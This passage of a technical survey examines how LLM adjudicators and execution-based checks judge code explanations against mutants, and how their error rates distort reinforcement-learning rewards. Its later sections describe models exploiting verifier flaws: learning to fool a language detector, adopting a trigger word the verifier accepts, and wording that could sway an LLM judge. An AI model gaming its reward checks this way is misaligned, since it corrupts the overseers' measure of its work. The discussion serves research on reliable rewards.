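The two approaches perform almost equally on the existing tests, and nearly all of the difference appears when CrossHair chooses the inputs. "Sound" here means that CrossHair found no violation within 60 seconds, which isn't a proof. Even with human-written contracts, CrossHair could confirm only 19 of the 31 real bugs, so 14 is close to the most it could have found.

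The wrong programs were the ones Endres and colleagues had used. In the 73.0% figure, a program counts as rejected if any sound contract out of ten attempts exposed it, so a single contract would reject fewer programs.

A precondition can also hide a mutation. If a model translated "returns the smallest element" into a contract that requires the heap to have exactly one element, the contract would always pass on the `heap[-1]` mutant. An adjudicator would see only a passing check and falsely accept the explanation.

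### Saving the earlier state: SpecProbe

Some claims compare the program's state before and after a call. To check "leaves the heap unchanged", an assertion needs a copy of the old heap:

```python
before = list(h.heap)     # saved before the call
result = h.get_min()
assert h.heap == before
```

In *SpecProbe*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) had models write each assertion in four parts: libraries to import, values to save before the call, values to save after it, and the condition. Their pipeline inserts these parts into the project's code, runs the tests, and labels each assertion matched, mismatched or non-executable.

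A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 1,500 examples that included written reasoning, revealed 80 of the 726 bugs in Defects4J. GPT-4o revealed 86, at 141 times the cost. For 95% of the bugs the smaller model revealed, the error report from the original failing test didn't mention the method that the assertion checked, so the assertion gave developers new information about where to look.

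On a single attempt, 72.3% of the small model's assertions compiled and 43.0% passed all the tests on the fixed code. So about 41% of those that compiled failed on code that was supposed to be correct. For GPT-4o, the figure was about 46%.

Zhang and colleagues describe one such failure. According to a comment, adding an option to a command line also adds all of its parent options. After more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the model asserted that the number of options rises by exactly one.

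### The circularity

When an assertion fails on the original program, either the explanation is false or its translation into the assertion is wrong, and the failure looks the same in both cases.

The studies above could mostly ignore this problem because they graded assertions and assumed the documentation was true, so a failure on the correct program meant the assertion was wrong. A study that grades the explanation itself cannot make that assumption.

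An obvious fix is to discard every assertion that fails on the original. This removes bad translations, but it also excuses false claims. Take the explanation "returns the largest element, or `None` if the heap is empty". It is false of `get_min` and should score nothing. A model translates it into two assertions:

```python
if heap:
    assert result == max(heap)    # fails on the original: discarded

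if not heap:
    assert result is None         # passes on the original: kept
```

The second assertion then goes up against the three mutants of `get_min` that behave differently from the original:

| Mutant | What the remaining assertion shows |
|---|---|
| `heap[0]` to `heap[-1]` | passes, so the mutant survives |
| `if not self.heap` to `if self.heap` | the mutant crashes on an empty heap instead of returning `None` |
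| `return None` to `return 0` | fails |

A false explanation gets 2/3, the same as the true explanation "returns the smallest element in the heap" got under a perfect adjudicator. (The second mutant earns a point only if the adjudicator treats a crash as a contradiction. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for postconditions, records crashes separately from violations.)

Richter and Wehrheim found a faithful assertion that failed on a reference program. A square-root function was documented as precise up to a limit called `eps`, and the models translated this as `abs(result * result - c) < eps`. For `c` = 2 and `eps` = 0.25, the function returned 1.5. Since 1.5² is 2.25, the error was exactly 0.25, and the assertion failed. Richter and Wehrheim concluded that the documentation did not match the code, and reported this to the dataset's developers. A rule that discards failing assertions would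 have hidden this mismatch.

Suppose that 90% of claims are true, that 40% of the assertions written from true claims fail on the original (close to the small model's rate), and that 80% of those written from false claims do. Out of 100 claims, 36 true ones and 8 false ones would then produce a failing assertion. The rule would discard all 44, which would be right 82% of the time but would miss eight of the ten false claims.

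Sometimes an explanation is ambiguous and has no single right translation into an assertion. In an example from Endres and colleagues, a function called `remove_duplicates` turns `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` into `[1, 3, 4]`. Its description didn't make clear whether to remove every copy of a repeated number or keep one. GPT-4 wrote one assertion for each reading, and only one of them passed on the correct program.

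### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to translate each claim several times and reject it only if every translation fails. GPT-4o wrote at least one assertion that passed all the tests in 86.2% of Zhang and colleagues' tasks when it had ten attempts, up from 44.0% with one. Using ten translations would reduce false rejections, but it takes ten times as many model calls and makes false acceptances more likely. For the false claim "returns the largest element", one of the ten could easily be `isinstance(result, int)`, which would pass, so the claim would be accepted. Requiring most translations to pass would be stricter, though translations from the same model may share a mistake.

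Another remedy is to improve the translation. In *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026), a model builds each specification from small parts in a simple, purpose-built language. This caught more bugs in Defects4J than the other methods tested. Better translations would leave fewer failures to explain, but they wouldn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means.

A more direct check is to give an assertion wrong results that it should reject. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses this idea to find weak postconditions without designing mutants. For the claim "returns the smallest element", one such case would be the heap `[1, 3, 2]` with the result 2. `result == min(heap)` rejects this case, but `isinstance(result, int)` accepts it and is therefore too weak.

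Someone has to choose these wrong results using only the explanation. If they come from the code, the check would also reject `result in heap` as a translation of "returns an element of the heap", even though the translation is accurate. Replacing it with something stronger would give a vague explanation a higher score than it deserves. *POSTCONDBENCH* goes further when creating its reference answers. It gives a model the original method and the mutants, and asks for postconditions that hold for the original and fail for the mutants. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a mutation score produced this way would hardly depend on the explanation.

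People can also read the assertions that fail. To build their training data, Zhang and colleagues had four senior PhD students review the assertions that failed on code assumed to be correct. The students had an average of eight years of Java experience. Only failures on the original program need human review, so the work doesn't grow with the number of mutants. At the speed and pay used earlier for human raters, one check for each of 100 explanations would take about 3.7 hours and cost about $220. But the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study accepted half of the incorrect assertions they saw, so a single reader may not be enough. Regenerating the code, as CASCADE does, is a cheaper way to separate bad translations from false claims, though it also discards many correct findings.

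### Claims that cannot be executed

Some claims can't be translated into useful assertions. An example is the explanation "returns the smallest element in constant time, so that the scheduler can quickly pick the next job; the heap is a plain list to save memory". Only the claim that it returns the smallest element is about the result. The others concern efficiency, purpose and a design reason.

A program could estimate efficiency by timing the method on larger and larger heaps, but timings vary from run to run. The other two claims depend on the rest of the project and on what the developers were thinking, and no output of `get_min` can contradict them.

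Other claims can be executed but don't fit a postcondition. A method that throws an exception never returns a result to check. Endres and colleagues didn't cover exceptions, which partly explains why TOGA, a tool that predicts a test's expected outcome, caught 37 bugs that their postconditions missed. A claim such as "removing an item right after adding it returns the same item" involves two method calls, so an ordinary test suits it better.

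An adjudicator could mark claims it can't execute as "undecided", but it still needs a verdict on the whole explanation:

- **Counting undecided claims as false** rejects every explanation that mentions a purpose, so all of them score zero.
- **Counting them as true** lets a false statement about purpose or efficiency through.
- **Leaving them out** gives the same verdict as counting them as true, because an explanation is true if all of its remaining claims are.
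- **Passing the uncertainty on** makes the whole explanation undecided unless another claim is false. An explanation with a purpose claim can then never be accepted on the original, and so can never receive a score.

Leaving the claims out is the most workable choice, but the score should then be reported with its coverage, the share of claims that received a verdict. The explanation above would get the same mutation score as "returns the smallest element", even though its coverage is only one in four.

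Coverage falls further if failed translations also count as undecided. An adjudicator that discards 40% of the assertions from true claims gives no verdict on the claims behind them, even though those claims could have been tested by execution. Reporting uncheckable claims and failed translations separately would show whether low coverage comes from the explanations or from the translator. A label like "non-executable" can hide this difference, because an assertion that doesn't compile may come from a checkable claim.

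### Showing the behaviour to a judge

*METAMON* uses an LLM to judge recorded behaviour instead of translating claims into assertions. The LLM sees the documentation and a result that EvoSuite recorded from the program, but not the code inside the method.

In the study's main example, a Java method extracts the package name from a longer name. A mutation made the method start at the second character instead of the first, so it returned "ine" for "line.separator". EvoSuite recorded this output as `assertEquals("ine", string0)`. The judge had to work out from the documentation that the output should have been "line".

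The study made mutants of methods from five projects in Defects4J and recorded the mutants' behaviour in tests. It then ran each test on the unmutated code, labelling the recorded behaviour "incorrect" if the test failed and "correct" if it passed. Every test labelled "incorrect" therefore contained a witness input, on which the mutant and the original code behaved differently, so equivalent mutants couldn't enter the data as wrong behaviour. The final dataset had 4,741 tests with each label.

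GPT-3.5 could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable". The study combined its ten answers about each result, half of them to the negated form, into a score from −1 (always inconsistent with the documentation) to 1 (always consistent). Because the two kinds of test were equally common, the published precision and recall are enough to calculate both error rates:

| Reject if the score is at or below | Wrong behaviour rejected | Correct behaviour rejected | J |
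|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 48.0% | 18.5% | 0.30 |
| −0.4 | 19.9% | 1.6% | 0.18 |

These rates are for one recorded result. Suppose the adjudicator records ten results from the original program and rejects the explanation if the judge objects to any of them. If the errors were independent, the first cutoff would reject a true explanation 87% of the time, making it almost useless here despite its higher J. The second would reject a true explanation about 15% of the time.

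Most results scored exactly 0, either because every answer was "undecidable" or because the answers cancelled out. The documentation often lacked the detail needed to decide, even though the study kept only methods whose documentation covered both the parameters and the return value. For a mutation score, "undecidable" should usually count as accepting the explanation, because an omission doesn't make an explanation false.

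Offering the "undecidable" option slightly improved the combined score, but the option helped only when used with the negated questions. Without them, it made the score a worse predictor of which results were wrong.

The study also examined 21 wrong results that GPT-3.5 had confidently accepted. Sixteen were failures of reasoning, three required information about other code, and two came from documentation that lacked detail. In one of the reasoning failures, the recorded behaviour was that comparing 1/2 with 1/3 gives −1, meaning that 1/2 is smaller, and GPT-3.5 agreed. GPT-4 gave cases of this kind an average score of −0.156, which at least has the correct sign. A leading model from 2026 would be very unlikely to get such a comparison wrong.

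### Where the errors enter

When a model translates claims into assertions, it can make mistakes only in the translation, because a computer then checks the original and every mutant in the same way. But a mistranslated assertion is also applied to every program. If it is too strong, it fails on the original and the explanation loses its whole score. If it is too weak, it passes on many mutants that it should fail on.

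With recorded behaviour, the computer runs the program first and the model then judges the results, so the model's mistakes come at the end. The model judges each result separately, so one wrong verdict on a mutant lowers the score by at most one point. Errors on the original are as damaging as before. If the judge finds that the explanation doesn't match the original's behaviour, a bad translation can't be the cause, but it is still unclear whether the explanation is false or the judge is wrong.

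| | Assertions | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | translates each claim once | judges every recorded result |
| Typical mistake | a condition that is too strong or too weak | working out the wrong expected result |
| How far one mistake spreads | to the original and every mutant | to one program |
| If no input is a witness | false acceptance | false acceptance |
| Effect of a telling method name | the assertion may include more than the explanation says | the judge may expect more than the explanation says |

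The last row shows the same problem that the name `get_min` causes for generated tests. *METAMON*'s prompt includes the full method name, so an adjudicator built on *METAMON* would also need to replace that name with a neutral one.

Neither approach shows the model the mutant's code, so comments and variable names in the code can't mislead it as they do ordinary LLM judges. For 100 explanations with three claims each, turning the claims into assertions takes 300 translations, however many mutants there are. For the same explanations, judging five recorded results from each original and each of its 20 mutants, with ten questions per result as in *METAMON*, would take 105,000 model calls.

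## How wrong verdicts become wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write explanations. The model writes several, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. If the reward is the explanation's mutation score, the adjudicator's mistakes produce wrong rewards, and the model learns from those too. Two error rates are enough for a first estimate of how much this harms training.

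### The expected reward

As before, *a* is the chance of accepting a true explanation, *b* is the chance of accepting a false one, and J = *a* − *b*. The share of mutants for which the explanation is actually false is *d*.

The adjudicator rejects the explanation for a share 1 − *b* of the mutants that contradict it. It also wrongly rejects it for a share 1 − *a* of the other mutants. The expected share of mutants rejected is therefore

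*d*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *a*) + *d*J

This share counts only if the adjudicator accepts the explanation for the original program. If errors on the original and the mutants are independent, the expected reward is the product of the two:

- **True of the original:** *a* × [(1 − *a*) + *d*J]
- **False of the original:** *b* × [(1 − *a*) + *d*J]

A faithful explanation might be false of 80% of the mutants, a true but vague one false of 10%, and a third false of the original and every mutant. With *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.20, the expected reward for the faithful explanation is 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70), or about 0.59.

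| Explanation | Perfect adjudicator | *a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.20 | *a* = 0.58, *b* = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (*d* = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| True but vague (*d* = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| False of every version (*d* = 1) | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first imperfect adjudicator has a J of 0.70, better than most in the literature, but it still rewards a false explanation slightly more than a vague one. The second has a J of 0.12 and barely distinguishes the three kinds of explanation.

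The expected gap between two true explanations is *a*J times the difference in their *d*. For the faithful and vague explanations, the gap is 0.44 with the first adjudicator and 0.05 with the second, about a ninth as large.

If errors are independent, an explanation that is false of every version earns *b*(1 − *b*), because the adjudicator must wrongly accept it once and then rightly reject it. A true explanation that no mutant contradicts earns *a*(1 − *a*). Both products peak at 0.25, when *b* or *a* is one half, so an uninformative explanation earns the most when the adjudicator is equally likely to accept or reject it.

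The independence assumption is doubtful because the original and its mutants are nearly the same program. If an adjudicator accepts a false explanation because it misreads a line that every version shares, it will probably accept the explanation for the mutants too. The explanation then scores 0 instead of 0.16. This tendency to repeat a verdict also lowers the faithful explanation's score, which depends on the adjudicator changing its verdict from one version to the next.

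### J from published figures

Earlier sections give both error rates for several adjudicators, so we can do the same calculation for each. Kiecker and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini directly about documentation in four ways. J was between 0.09 and 0.12 each time, and the table uses the best result. J was 0.18 for both their tool, CASCADE, and Kang and colleagues' document testing. The last row comes from Jin and Chen's test of GPT-4o on short programs.

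| Adjudicator | *a* | *b* | J | Faithful | Vague | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Document testing | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| CASCADE | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, short programs | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Document testing and CASCADE have the same J but would produce very different rewards. CASCADE separates the faithful explanation from the vague one more clearly, because it rarely rejects a true explanation of the original. But it accepts 79% of false explanations, so the false explanation gets as much reward as the faithful one. In practice the false explanation would probably get less, since tests that miss a false claim on the original will often miss it on the mutants. GPT-4o has about the same J as the adjudicator with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.20, yet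 it would give the false explanation a reward of 0.02, compared with the adjudicator's 0.16.

None of these figures comes from explanations judged against mutants. CASCADE's pairs differed in documentation, not code, Kang and colleagues used unmodified methods, and Jin and Chen's programs came with task descriptions. Error rates on mutants could be higher or lower. Most of the models are also old. The table illustrates how the two error rates combine, and its rewards shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

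### What averaging over mutants removes

One might hope that 20 mutants would even out the mistakes. They do if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each of *k* verdicts has variance *v*, and any two of them have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average = (*v* / *k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

The variance is inversely proportional to the number of mutants when ρ = 0, but when ρ is above 0 it never falls below *v*ρ, however many mutants there are. A set of *k* correlated verdicts carries as much information as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones, which can't exceed 1/ρ.

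Here is the standard deviation of the share rejected when an explanation is false of every mutant and *b* is 0.20:

| Mutants | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The 0.53 was measured, though in mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen model answer nearly 25,000 maths problems eight times each and scored the answers with rule-based checkers. Errors on the eight answers to one problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts were worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with a written unit and about 0.69 for answers with a square root, which fits a checker that misjudges certain forms of answer. Some of the correlation may only reflect that hard problems produce more errors, and Xin doesn't try to separate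 the two effects.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for one explanation judged against many mutants, but it is likely to be high. The adjudicator reads the same sentence each time, next to almost the same code, so if it misreads an ambiguous word once, it will probably do so again. With executed tests, any mistake in translating a claim into a test carries over to every mutant.

Adding judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine LLM judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

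Averaging also does not remove bias. With unlimited mutants and independent errors, the share rejected converges to (1 − *a*) + *d*J rather than *d*. The original program gets only one verdict, so adding mutants does not reduce the error in that verdict. An adjudicator with *a* = 0.58 gives 42% of faithful explanations a reward of zero.

### Training on the reward

As of October 2026, no published training run appears to have used mutants to reward explanations. The nearest ones reward something that a computer can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) made 7,358 buggy mutants of short Python programs and trained a model to find the faults. The model can answer that a program is correct, which earns 0.3 whether or not it is. It can instead give a witness input, which earns a separate amount if the mutant misbehaves on it. Running both programs on that input shows whether it does, so no one has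 to interpret prose. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) rewards coding agents for writing tests that catch mutants. A test that only checks that the reported error is gone catches at most one mutant and earns almost nothing.

The evidence on wrong rewards therefore comes from models trained on code and mathematics, where an automatic checker, or verifier, marks each answer right or wrong.

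Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what verifier errors do to a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
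4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Correct answers receive an average reward of *a*, and wrong ones an average of *b*. Step 3 subtracts the same number from both and divides both by the same standard deviation, σ. The average advantage of correct answers therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ.

If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong and η is the size of each update, then in the simplest case *p* changes at the rate

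−η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Everything in this expression apart from J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above 0, stay equally common on average if it is 0, and become more common if it is below 0. The last factor makes learning slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the model never writes a correct answer, training has no correct answers to reinforce, even with a perfect verifier.

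The size of J still matters a lot. When half the answers are wrong, J/σ is 1.41 for the adjudicator with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.20, but 0.24 for the one with *a* = 0.58 and *b* = 0.46. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. By the same rule, a J of 0.12 would multiply it by about eight.

This analysis doesn't carry over exactly to mutation scores, because they can fall between 0 and 1. How well a graded reward separates good explanations from bad ones depends on the gap between their average rewards relative to the random spread around each. With 20 mutants and independent errors, the weaker adjudicator gives the faithful and the vague explanation average rewards 0.05 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 around each. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 200 scored explanations of each kind, compared with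 one or two with the better adjudicator.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers to each prompt. They took the true result from unit tests and flipped it at random, at rates they chose. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

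| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The effect changed direction at J = 0, and a verifier slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The verifier in the second row has the same error rates as the better adjudicator in the worked example, and it preserved nearly three-quarters of the improvement that perfect verdicts gave.

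The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, in favour of the verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Rad and colleagues link this to their results on how fast learning slows down late in training, but those results favour a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Their basic equation explains the early part of training better. When only 13% of answers are correct, J/σ is about 1.6 for the verifier whose only errors are false rejections and 0.7 for the one whose only errors are false acceptances. The few correct answers that earn a 1 stand out when most rewards are 0, but not when most are 1.

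The paper's larger claim is that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. The experiments don't establish this, because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped, and the paper leaves open what would have happened later. The claim also assumes that nothing limits how far training can move the model. Many training runs add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model (a KL penalty), and Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles at an error rate that depends on J, which more training wouldn't reduce.

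### Errors that a model can learn to cause

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, and that some models tolerate many of them. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a maths benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But in the same study a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In another study, which combined random flips with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. A positive J doesn't guarantee that training will help with real judges either. In a third study, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the model worse than before.

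They also conclude, based mainly on the experiment above, that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same J. Language models used as verifiers tend to accept wrong answers. On one maths benchmark, an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Judges of code and documentation don't consistently show this tendency, since most of Jin and Chen's models rejected far too much.

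According to Gupta and Joshi, whether the model in training can find and reproduce an error matters more than either rate. The model can't learn to reproduce a random flip, but a systematic error depends on a recognisable feature of the answer, which the model can learn to include. It might do this with the surface features that sway an LLM judge of explanations.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built such errors into a verifier. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, both models improved from about 20% to 90% correct. The researchers then added systematic errors to the verifier, one at a time.

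False rejections did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using the format and then learnt almost as well as usual. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learnt to fool the language detector.

False acceptances were worse. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full marks, so further training didn't improve the models, and they levelled off at a lower level. A second verifier wrongly accepted only the close answers on one side of the correct value, which halved the range. It made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, apparently because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

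In another version, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at about 64% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% under the accurate verifier. The second word was part of a way of answering that usually gave wrong results, and the model learned that way of answering along with the word.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, their term for how much better or worse than average the answers with a given feature really are. A feature leads to collapse if it is common at the start and goes with bad answers, and to a plateau if it goes with good answers. A rare feature that goes with bad answers usually disappears before the model can exploit it. J at the start of training doesn't measure how common a feature is or whether it goes with good or bad answers.

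Some systematic errors are not exploitable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete test suites raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on other problems, and the false acceptances didn't spread over 800 steps. A missing test may be hard to exploit if the model gets no information about which input the tests omit. Document testing could have a similar advantage over a judge that responds to wording.

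The mutation score also gives some protection against phrases that manipulate the adjudicator. A phrase that makes the adjudicator accept everything earns nothing, because the adjudicator also accepts the explanation for the mutants, and a phrase that makes it reject everything fails on the original program. A model could earn more than 0.25 with an empty or false explanation only by finding wording that the adjudicator accepts for the original program and rejects for the mutants.

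Line-by-line narration of the code might do that with a judge that compares phrases and symbols. Since such narration is usually true, its conditional advantage could well be positive, and training would then probably plateau. The model would narrate every program accurately, but the reward would not teach it to say what the program is for. This is a guess based on experiments with sums.

### Why error rates drift

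The values of *a* and *b* measured before training may not hold later, even if the adjudicator stays the same, because the model's explanations change. Suppose that at the start, 80% of the false explanations are obviously wrong and the adjudicator accepts 5% of them. The other 20% are subtly wrong and it accepts 80% of those, so *b* is 0.20 overall. Training removes the obvious mistakes first. Once subtle mistakes make up 80% of the false explanations, *b* is 0.65, and if *a* stays at 0.90, J falls from 0.70 to 0.25.

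One study in the review by Gupta and Joshi found a change of this kind, though it compared weaker and stronger models rather than observing training. The share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got better. False rejections can also shift, since the same verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest. The change is even faster if a model exploits a systematic error, as in the runs where false acceptances approached 100% within 50 steps.

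### Correcting for known error rates

If *a* and *b* are known, the reward can make up for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The first, backward correction, replaces each verdict (1 or 0) with

(verdict − *b*) / J

If the judge accepts true answers at a rate of *a* = 0.90 and false ones at a rate of *b* = 0.20, the reward is 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.29 for a rejection. True answers then earn 1 on average and false ones earn 0. With *a* = 0.58 and *b* = 0.46, the rewards become 4.5 and −3.8. The averages stay the same, but each reward is so far from the correct value of 1 or 0 that training could become unstable.

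Forward correction avoids dividing by J and needs only *a*. An accepted answer gets a weight of 1 − *a*, and a rejected one gets −*a*. The average weight is 0 for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers.

Neither correction has any effect if the algorithm then normalises the rewards within each group. Both only shift and scale the original verdicts, and normalisation undoes this by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip normalisation and use the corrected values directly.

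They estimated the false rejection rate during training, which allows for some drift. A rule-based checker gave the rewards, and a small language model reviewed a random sample of its rejections. The number it overturned gave the estimate. These are the average shares of problems solved at the first attempt on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker with reviews | Reviews and forward correction |
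|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone, a modest but consistent gain across the four models. The LLM judge was the worst source of reward for all four, and training with it left the Llama model worse than before.

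The gain was much larger with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered the smallest Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, and forward correction raised it to 31.9%. This is encouraging because these errors violate the assumption that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. But Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, where the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, forward correction failed even with the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to cause.

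A mutation score would need two corrections, one for the verdict on the original and one for the share of mutants rejected:

[(verdict on the original − *b*) / J] × [(share rejected − (1 − *a*)) / J]

If errors are independent and both rates are right, this averages 0.80, 0.10 and 0 for the three explanations in the worked example, the same as a perfect adjudicator. It also requires judging the mutants when the adjudicator has rejected the explanation for the original. But dividing by J twice multiplies random variation by about 2 when J is 0.70 and by about 69 when J is 0.12. With 20 mutants, the second bracket alone, which should lie between 0 and 1, would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. No study appears to have tried this. Reviewing only the rejections wouldn't supply *b*.

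Occasional use of a trusted verifier helps with systematic errors too. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used the accurate verifier on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and the models usually kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded.

For explanations, the trusted verdicts would probably have to come from people. Each step in that experiment scored 256 answers. At the speed Kaufman and colleagues measured, one person would need about 200 hours to judge 256 explanations, each against an original program and 20 mutants. Judging every tenth step of a 500-step run would take about 10,000 hours and cost about $600,000 at $60 an hour. The programmers in the Kaufman study also had a J of only 0.23.
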